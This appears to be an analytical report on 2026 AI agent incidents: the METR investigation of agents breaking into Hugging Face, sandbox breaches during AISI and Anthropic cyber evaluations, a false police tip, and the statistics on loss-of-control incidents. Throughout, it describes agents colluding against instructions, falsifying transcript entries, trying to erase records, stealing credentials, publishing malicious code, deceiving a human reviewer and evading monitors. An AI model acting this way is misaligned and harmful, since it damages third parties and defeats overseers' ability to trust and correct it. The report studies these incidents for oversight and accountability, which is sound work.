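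The sample covers only messages that were still on the main board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. It excludes messages that agents sent through outside services or other parts of Artifactory, though OpenAI thinks those other parts carried at most 5 per cent of the unauthorised traffic in Artifactory. It also excludes any messages deleted before the copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages and saw none succeed, but by 20 July agents had administrator rights over machines that ran Artifactory.

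A sample of 100 random messages also cannot rule out rare events. If one message in a thousand revealed something far worse than the rest, the sample would miss it about nine times in ten. The gaps in the transcripts are a particular concern here because they fall at the ends of runs and around resets rather than at random. Some agents were trying to cause resets so that they would lose part of their record.

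### Falsified entries

At least 96 of these transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain entries that agents had falsified, so even a complete set would be misleading. The false entries show a command that the machine did not run, or a result that the command did not produce. In one case, a command that should have returned "REAL" is shown returning "SPOOFTEST". The agents' reasoning indicates that they were preparing to fool a scorer they imagined, and the investigators found no sign that they had humans in mind, but the entries would also mislead a human who relied on them.

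All the falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, and the preparations for them were visible earlier in the same transcripts. The true number is probably higher, because the AI classifier missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. An earlier search for deception, on a smaller set of transcripts, had detected no falsification.

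METR argues against undetected tampering on the grounds that there is a wide gap between these crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up if agents had progressed from one to the other. This argument is good for the days up to 13 July, when agents posted their advances on the board for others to copy, but much weaker for the following week. Agents then broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the investigators, whose remit ended on the 13th, could not rule out that some of them used the new access to rewrite older records. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, often to erase what they had already done.

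As with server logs, an overseer can guard against this by comparing important entries with a record that the agent could not reach. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering on the same day that their stolen credentials no longer worked. The two records agree, and it is hard to see how an agent could have arranged that.

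### AI agents as investigators

Three investigators could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched and labelled the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they had to take much of the analysis on trust because the messages in the transcripts were in a private shorthand and the analysis itself was often hard to follow.

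Some of the analysis agents' work was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other mistakes remain.

The analysis also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents under investigation. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. In a New York Times article republished in The Indian Express, Wijk described the AI analysis as, above all, "very credulous".

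The third worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. A model that had cooperated with other agents against its instructions might do so again while analysing the incident. The investigators did not notice the analysis agents lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When an analysis agent claims to have found the action that wrote a particular message, a person can check the transcript. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier and could be off by a fair amount, but it is broadly consistent with the board's traffic, about 60 per cent of which concerned the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. Findings about what agents did not do are the most likely to be wrong. The investigators report that agents very rarely reasoned about evading detection by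 humans, and that only three to six of them considered alerting a person (none did). Both findings require an analysis agent that catches nearly every instance, and a credulous one will explain some of them away.

Future investigators could measure how reliably an AI detects deception in transcripts by planting known examples and counting how many it finds. They could also have a model from another company repeat the search. Operators may resist that, because it would expose their models' raw reasoning to a competitor's system. OpenAI considered such text so sensitive that it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts, and the investigators had to paraphrase the others.

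METR says in its defence that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. That is surely right, although the other possible remedy was to allow more time.

### What stated reasoning proves about motive

A chain of thought is better evidence of what an agent had taken into account than of why it acted. Agents repeatedly wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, which rules out the innocent explanation that they mistook a real company for their assigned target. The investigators scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for an agent that had decided the hack was part of its task and found none. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

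Motive is harder to establish, because a model can write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. Many agents did not even have a clear reason. The first agent to gain the ability to run code on Hugging Face's servers had noted only that other agents' logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left.

Still, the stated motive arguably deserves more weight here than usual, because the agents do not seem to have written their reasoning for an audience. They worked hard at falsifying commands but showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, and one wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which would give its models less reason to make them look good. The same text would be much weaker evidence if a developer rewarded or punished what models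 write in their chains of thought.

The agents' behaviour also fits what they wrote. They already had a way to produce answers, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so stolen solutions would have helped them little. Some agents risked or wrecked their own runs to obtain information about the scorer for the others. An agent that only wanted to pass its own task would not do this, so this behaviour is stronger evidence of motive than any sentence in a transcript. The decline of the attack on 12 July adds little support. The agents may have given up because they had found nothing useful about the scorer at Hugging Face, but a large share of them stopped running at about 01:30 that morning, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and this alone would explain the decline.

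Agents' written reasoning sometimes appeared to affect their actions. One agent came across somebody's email credentials, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Such cases were rare, and most agents that expressed an ethical doubt carried on.

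Some agents attached bland descriptions to malicious files without writing anything about a human reader, although the person most likely to be misled was someone at Hugging Face. An overseer should judge whether such an action is deceptive by what it would lead somebody to believe, and give little weight to the absence of a stated intention to deceive.

To establish that an interest in the scorer caused the attack, someone would have to change that condition, for instance by telling the agents that nothing will read their transcripts, and see whether the agents still break in. This requires running the model, and OpenAI had closed off access to the main one.

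### The dispute over terms

OpenAI chose the period under review, and nearly everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the quality of its safeguards and its plans for repair. The investigators could read the logs only on the premises. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and its comments on emphasis and tone led to edits. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not disclose, and they wrote that it had not.

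This statement is useful because it lets readers distinguish a trade secret from a suppressed finding. But the disclosed gaps are still a problem. One of them concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model, which anyone trying to learn where the behaviour came from would examine first.

According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, said that the investigation "only covered a small part" of what happened and arguably not the most important part. In his view, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has dealt with the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the whole arrangement. She argued that investigators get access to aircraft and nuclear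 systems even though the companies that make them also have intellectual property to protect, and that AI developers could allow the same.

Her comparison is a strong answer to the claim that trade secrets make deep access impossible, but it is a weaker guide to what investigators would find once they had access. A flight recorder is useful after a crash partly because it is built to survive one and the crew has little chance to rewrite it. The agents had tried to rewrite their transcripts, and OpenAI's system for running tests had no record with similar protection. Investigators with air-accident powers would have obtained the later transcripts, but with no guarantee that they were accurate.

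METR explains in a footnote that it accepted the terms because its work depends on good relationships with companies and it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It admits that these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. An overseer can reasonably trust the facts in such a report more than its tone. For example, METR praised OpenAI as forthcoming, but it also hopes to be invited back.

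The praise also had some basis. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, raised the limits on how much text they could process, and eventually provided the larger set of transcripts. But how OpenAI came to provide it is probably the best argument for compulsory access. On 3 August the investigators proposed broader data as an option, and said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the data the investigators already had, because assembling the rest would take much longer. It changed its mind only after the next draft stated that the transcripts contained a minority of the relevant activity. The falsified entries came to light on the visit that followed, which OpenAI had no obligation to offer.

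An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement quoted by The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR proposed for such investigations before the August report. Companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it.

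For this, the researchers would need to do the following:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training

METR would also like ablation tests, in which the developer trains a model without certain parts of the data to see what they contributed. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In August the three investigators could read the transcripts, talk to staff and use GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not run the main model, and tracing the behaviour's origin in training was outside their scope. Their report is a good account of what the agents did in one week, but under METR's proposal it would be the first half of an investigation.

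### Who should investigate

Operators, the outsiders they invite and a public body with legal powers would each bring something that the others lack.

| | Operator alone | Invited outsiders | Statutory board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | None yet for AI incidents in the US; bills in Congress |
| Who chooses the questions | The operator | Both, within the operator's limits | The board, within its legal remit |
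| Access to evidence | Everything the operator kept | Whatever the operator agrees to share | Whatever the law lets the board demand |
| Control over publication | The operator | The outsiders write and the operator can redact | The board, subject to rules on sensitive material |
| Main reason for doubt | It is judging itself | They depend on the next invitation | It may start late, and members may have ties to the industry |

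The operator has to begin the investigation, because only it can act within hours and knows its own systems. The argument for a statutory board is about what happens afterwards. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies now largely manage the investigation and reporting of their own breaches, and that critics say this gives them too much control, given their conflicts of interest.

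The US government has tried a version of this for ordinary cyberattacks. An executive order by President Biden called for review boards modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board included experts from government and industry. At a congressional hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that such a board needed subpoena power (the power to make legally binding demands for evidence), because companies have a profit motive to protect some of the information. The newspaper also noted that conflicts of interest would be hard to remove from the board, since cybersecurity specialists move between government and the companies. After the board ended, four Democratic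 senators asked the head of the Department of Homeland Security to bring it back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would require a board by law, which would make it harder for an administration to disband. Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act is the stronger of the two. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent board of five members that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. The board would also study near-misses and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them.

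The other is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced on 18 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Each investigation would need approval from a majority of the board's members. The board could not regulate companies or enforce rules against them. Its findings would not establish civil or criminal liability, which could make staff more candid. Much would depend on the bill's rules for access to information, because a board that could only request it would be in the same position as METR.

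A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the developers of the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations, among other duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

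Even a board with subpoena power might not have investigated the Hugging Face case as METR did. Markey's bill covers major incidents in federal civilian systems and others, particularly those that support critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether a company that hosts AI models qualifies. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own network, which Shlegeris considers the more important event, did its damage inside the developer and might come before the board only as a near-miss. METR's root-cause proposal also requires investigators to run the model and search its training data, and a subpoena for documents would not by itself let them do either. The board would also need staff who can read a million-token transcript and recognise a falsified command. Few people have these skills, and most of them work for AI developers or for groups that need the developers' cooperation, so a new board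 would have to recruit from those organisations.

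## Incidents at other laboratories, evaluators and public bodies

The Hugging Face intrusion left traces with two companies and several bystanders, so their accounts could be checked against each other. Most of the other cases from 2026 are known through a disclosure by whoever ran the agent. They are still worth comparing because they show how long operators took to notice and whether the fault lay in the test or the agent.

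### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures what advanced models can do, including how well they carry out cyberattacks. In late July 2026 it tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. The agents had to break into the networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

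Most of the 19 came from one long effort by one agent. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly decided that a developer on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, was connected to its target, because his email address used a domain it had seen in the test environment. It proposed a change to his project that contained malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, publicly warned the developer. The agent altered the code, denied the accusation and had a second invented person vouch for it. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, shows it planning to delay the second person's comment so that it would look independent. Demir began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The developer rejected the change.

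AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security software flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had started up to three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Demir had spotted the malicious code during the run, but he did not realise that he was arguing with an AI system, which only AISI's records could show.

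OpenAI (2026) reports that in the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model found a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible, and used it to look for a way into the simulated network.

### Anthropic's three searches

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three breaches found in that search, all in hacking exercises in test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The environments had no internet access according to the instructions, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did.

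In four runs, Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported only in a later account that the model also deleted records.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry, because it expected its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one that belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In the third case, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application.

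In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered that this first search had missed some transcripts. They contained a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

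In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it sells commercially, had submitted a false witness statement to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it landed on a police page about an unsolved homicide. In its statement, the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the message as spam, and Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, found no sign that it had diverted police resources. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, as Entrepreneur's *Claude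 Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports, but the department never processed them.

The tip is consistent with the result of the wider search, which may not have covered that run or may have ranked it as less serious. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access. A model whose job is to use live websites will show these constantly, so finding a false statement among them requires a different search.

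### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had a similar incident in one of Irregular's environments. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic told Irregular about its own breaches, Irregular notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The description closely matches the Opus 4.7 case, so both models may have been doing the same exercise, and may even have hit the same victim. OpenAI adds that Irregular reported related incidents at other laboratories. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026), its entry on the AISI case, links to an August report that a Meta model exploited a flaw in a real outside service during a cyber evaluation.

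The table below shows how many days passed before someone responsible for the test noticed the event, and how many more passed before the affected party heard about it. Where a disclosure gives only a month, the figure is a range or an upper limit. The June date for the internal model is inferred from its reasoning, which mentions June 2026 as the date the model had seen.

| Case (2026) | What first revealed it | Was the limit stated to the agent? | Was the environment misconfigured? | Harm found | Days to detection | Further days to notice |
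|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests, 25–28 July | Alert about outgoing data | Partly: it named networks in and out of scope, but gave no rules for internet use | Internet access was deliberate; some runs had the wrong prompt | None identified, beyond brief access to a bystander's isolated environment | Up to 3 | At most 7 |
| Opus 4.7, April or later | Search of old transcripts | No; the prompt said there was no internet | Yes | User data taken, records deleted | At most 114 | 3 |
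| Mythos 5, April or later | Search of old transcripts | No; the prompt said there was no internet | Yes | Package ran on 15 systems; one company's database entered | At most 114 | 3 |
| Internal Anthropic model, probably June | Search of old transcripts | No; the prompt said there was no internet | Yes | A company's systems entered, files downloaded | About 24–53 | 3 |
| Early Opus 4.6, January | Second search of transcripts | No; the prompt said there was no internet | Yes | Settings changed, personal information read | About 180–250 | Not given; complete by early September |
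| OpenAI model at Irregular, date not given | Notice from Irregular | The prompt said there was no internet | Yes | One website exploited and operated | Not given | At most 6 after OpenAI heard |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic's test logs | Partly: nothing destructive, but forms not ruled out | No; using live websites was the task | Tip in police records, not investigated | 72 | At most 11 |

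The three-day figure is based on 27 July, the date on which Anthropic says it notified the organisations. Three days later, Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, which is the basis for the 72-day figure for the police tip. The upper limit of 11 days runs from that date to Anthropic's public disclosure on 9 October.

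Almost all of the delay in telling victims came before operators detected the incidents. Once operators knew, they usually told the victims within days, but at least one of Anthropic's July cases had gone unnoticed for 85 days or more. Anthropic did not know about the incident for most of the delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, but without the date on which OpenAI found out, we can't tell how much of that time came before detection.

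Victims were no quicker to notice the incidents, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions at all. Only one case in the table came to light within days, and it was also the only one in which a network alarm went off during the test. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would not necessarily have done better. When Anthropic later tried such a monitor on its incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the monitor reached the same conclusion.

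### Faulty tests or misbehaving agents

People who read these cases as configuration failures point out that somebody left access open and then told the agent to attack things. Anthropic took this view in July, writing that its models had been wrongly told they had no internet access and had "arguably reasonably" concluded that what they found was part of the exercise. Willison reads the AISI case similarly. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters.

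The opposing view is that the agents crossed limits they recognised or should have inferred. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The strongest support for this view comes from Anthropic (2026), which withdrew its July interpretation in a much longer assessment in September. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what the models said. It now found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

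For Mythos 5, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result that the original had received, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. The original had clearly made that judgement in about 1 per cent of its actions.

The next experiment tested more directly whether the model attacked because it mistakenly believed that everything was simulated. If so, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, edited the transcript to make the systems look more clearly real, and ran the model again. The share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it continued stayed at around 45 per cent. It dropped the original plan every time only when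 the results included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of reruns, it looked for a simulated registry to upload the package to.

This experiment is better evidence than any reading of a transcript, and METR could not run one like it on the main model in the Hugging Face case. However, each rerun inherits the earlier part of the transcript, so a model that is already misbehaving may simply continue, and Anthropic relied on AI graders to classify the results. The conclusions also come from the model's developer, but they are less favourable to Anthropic than its first account, so self-serving error is less of a concern. METR has agreed to carry out an independent investigation.

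Anthropic's other results partly support both sides. Researchers inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. So a clear limit in the instructions would probably have helped, as the configuration view predicts, but its effect might have worn off over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

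The internal research model recognised that it had entered a real company's systems and stopped without prompting, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. In the reruns, however, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so. In both cases, the tests had a design fault separate from the open network, because the agent could not quit once the exercise became impossible.

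In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was a real company, but it did not stop in any of them. Anthropic rates this as less worrying than the Mythos 5 case because the model assumed that the company was a permitted target, and because hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. That distinction is fair if the question is whether the model was honest with itself. But the model almost never checked its assumption, and a human tester who found a real company's user data would be expected to ask whether the company was a permitted target.

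In the AISI case, the instructions partly stated the limits. They listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but AISI never explained what the internet access was for. In some runs, AISI also gave agents working on the harder network the prompt for the easier one, which led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI acknowledges all of this, but reports that agents exceeded the limits even in some runs with the right instructions. It has not determined whether the agent knew that the people it was deceiving were real. The agent's plan to make a second reviewer look independent shows that it was trying to mislead a reader, but not whether it thought that reader was a real person or a character in the exercise.

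The false police tip is the hardest case to explain by configuration alone. No sandbox had failed, and nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Anthropic had told it not to submit anything destructive, and a fabricated witness statement in a homicide case is destructive on any ordinary reading. Still, people had designed a task that sent the model to fill in live forms with invented content, and had not excluded forms. OpenAI's November case of the unused email scripts also lacks an obvious configuration failure, and the company tentatively blamed its own training.

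The best evidence for an innocent mistake is OpenAI's test at Irregular, where OpenAI says the model mistook a real website for part of the simulation. But Anthropic gave the same explanation in July for very similar incidents, before it ran the experiments. OpenAI has published no comparable analysis, so its explanation is provisional.

In the five breaches in Irregular's environments, the agents could reach real systems because of how the environments were configured. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the networks had been closed. The configuration does not explain why the agents kept going after clear signs that the systems were real, and for Mythos 5 the evidence points to the model as the cause. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, the agents had also broken out of their environment themselves.

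### Why these cases do not give a rate

The incident rate calculated from these disclosures depends heavily on which runs are counted. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search found 6 runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, and its widest search found 7 in roughly 481 million, about one in 69 million. Although all three rates describe overlapping behaviour in similar models, Anthropic's two differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because Anthropic added transcripts in which a breach was unlikely or impossible.

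AISI's figure looks the most reliable, since staff reviewed every run. But the 10 runs were not independent, because the Mythos 5 agent left messages, accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The agents also had unfiltered hacking abilities, an open internet connection and, in some runs, a task that appeared impossible. The result shows what can happen in those conditions, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave in ordinary customer use, such as booking travel.

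A finding that a model did not do something in one set of cases may not hold in another. Anthropic reports that in its four incidents, Claude did not coordinate with other agents or try to conceal its actions. In AISI's tests, however, Mythos 5 offered to collaborate with other agents and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Both accounts can be accurate because each covers only the runs its investigators examined.

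The cases also became public close together for a reason unrelated to how often they happen. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an intrusion, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. Five of the seven cases in the table occurred in one vendor's environments. A laboratory that used other vendors or never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose, and one that did search could have kept its findings private.

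A better estimate would need the number of runs in which an agent could have crossed a limit, the share of such events that the search catches, and every result, including those from ordinary internal use. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not answered a question about how many times in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container.

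## Public claims and incident counts

Laboratories' disclosures cover only the runs that somebody decided to search, so people who want to know whether the problem is growing turn to outside sources such as users' posts, press stories and databases. On 29 August 2026, the Guardian reported a sharp rise in cases of AI escaping its users' control. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by AISI. It counted over 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's total, according to *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

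### How the Observatory counts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method and the first five months of results in *Scheming in the wild*. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, because users often share a screenshot when an AI system does something alarming. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat.

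This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked like disobedience or concealment, with no equally plausible mundane explanation. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

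The study calls these incidents "scheming-related". Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend, but a case could qualify by meeting only half of this definition, as with open disobedience or a lie about finished work. The category is therefore much wider than escape. One agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. A coding assistant claimed to have saved files it had not saved. Another entry concerns a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot reinforced a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide, which is very serious but is not a control incident in the US agencies' sense. Most of the harm in the collection was minor or easy to reverse, and the team found no catastrophic case.

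The evidence is also weaker than the total suggests. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which under the rubric means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level meant to concern a sceptical expert.

To check the scoring, two human experts and nine models rated the same 52 posts. Opus 4.6 agreed with the humans' consensus slightly better than the humans agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the team had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts qualified. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 screened posts, an error rate too low for a 52-post test to detect, it would create about 460 false reports, roughly half of the 895. Such errors would distort the total more than the trend,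 because false reports would grow only as fast as the number of posts screened.

Merging the posts introduced smaller errors. The study counts five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents. Two of them describe the deletion of the same production database, two describe the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the one that Fortune covered in July 2025, before the study period began. The software could also merge separate events that involved the same product, so there are probably some undercounts too. The team gave a "manual review" only to groups of three or more posts, and the appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for that review.

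### More incidents, more agents or more attention

Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over the study period. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two measures of how much people were posting:

| | 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 9 February – 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
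| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

If a fixed share of screened posts had been incidents, the count would have risen 1.7 times rather than 4.9 times, so the growth in posts leaves a factor of about 2.9 unexplained. The study's regression produces a similar result. Incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month before adjusting for the volume of posts and, based on the reported coefficient, by about 27 per cent a month afterwards. More talk about AI therefore explains part of the rise but not most of it.

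Growth in the use of agents could explain the rest. If agents misbehaved at a constant rate, their use would have had to nearly triple in the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. That is plausible, because OpenClaw, the open-source agent software behind several of the best-known cases, came out only in November 2025 and so could have contributed little or nothing to the first month. Several developers also released more capable agents during the winter. To separate the effect of more use from that of worse behaviour, the researchers would need the number of agent sessions in each month, which only developers hold. If use more than tripled, the rate of misbehaviour per session may have fallen.

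Attention can also affect the count in a way the comparison misses. Two widely shared cases occurred in the last month: an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and another deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite her orders to stop. The email case accounts for 112 of the 895 qualifying posts, which the study correctly merged into one incident. But people who read such posts may have checked their own agents' logs and learned to attach a transcript, which would raise the share of posts with good evidence even if agents behaved as before. The study lists this possibility, along with greater use and a real change in behaviour.

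The July figure is harder to interpret. If the Observatory still counts incidents the same way, "over 300" is close to the 319 recorded in the 32 days to 12 March, and the near-doubling from June would largely reverse an earlier fall. If the method has changed, the two figures are not comparable. July was also when Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed their intrusion, which gave users a strong reason to look for similar behaviour and post about it. The count is good evidence that users regularly encounter agents that disobey or mislead them, but not that agents became twice as likely to do so in a month.

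### METR's 44 incidents

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR collected cases from inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included agents escaping sandboxes, giving themselves extra permissions, inventing results and trying to hide what they had done.

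These cases should be easier to verify than posts on X, because a developer has the original run and can check what its staff asked for. The Observatory would also miss most cases like these, since employees rarely publish internal transcripts. But the information came from the companies themselves, and a company with better monitoring will have more incidents to share. The Decoder's account also does not give the number of runs that produced the 44 cases, so the total cannot be used as a rate or to rank the four developers. The cases do show that the behaviour occurred at more than one company, and METR had documented it two months before the July intrusion.

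The word "deliberately" calls for caution. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 showed how much work it takes to distinguish a mistaken belief from a choice to continue, and the 44 collected cases may not all have been tested this way.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue to which anyone can submit a report. Editors group reports about the same event under one number. Its titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because entries record claims made by sources, and the editors do not investigate the events themselves.

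*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, three are fairly clear cases of an agent overstepping: the Hugging Face intrusion, the deletion of Yue's emails, and a Claude model that posted details of its sandbox escape on public websites during a test. A fourth, about bad advice from an internal Meta agent, is arguable. Most of the others involve people who used AI for crime or tricked an AI system. The Observatory counted over 300 incidents in July alone.

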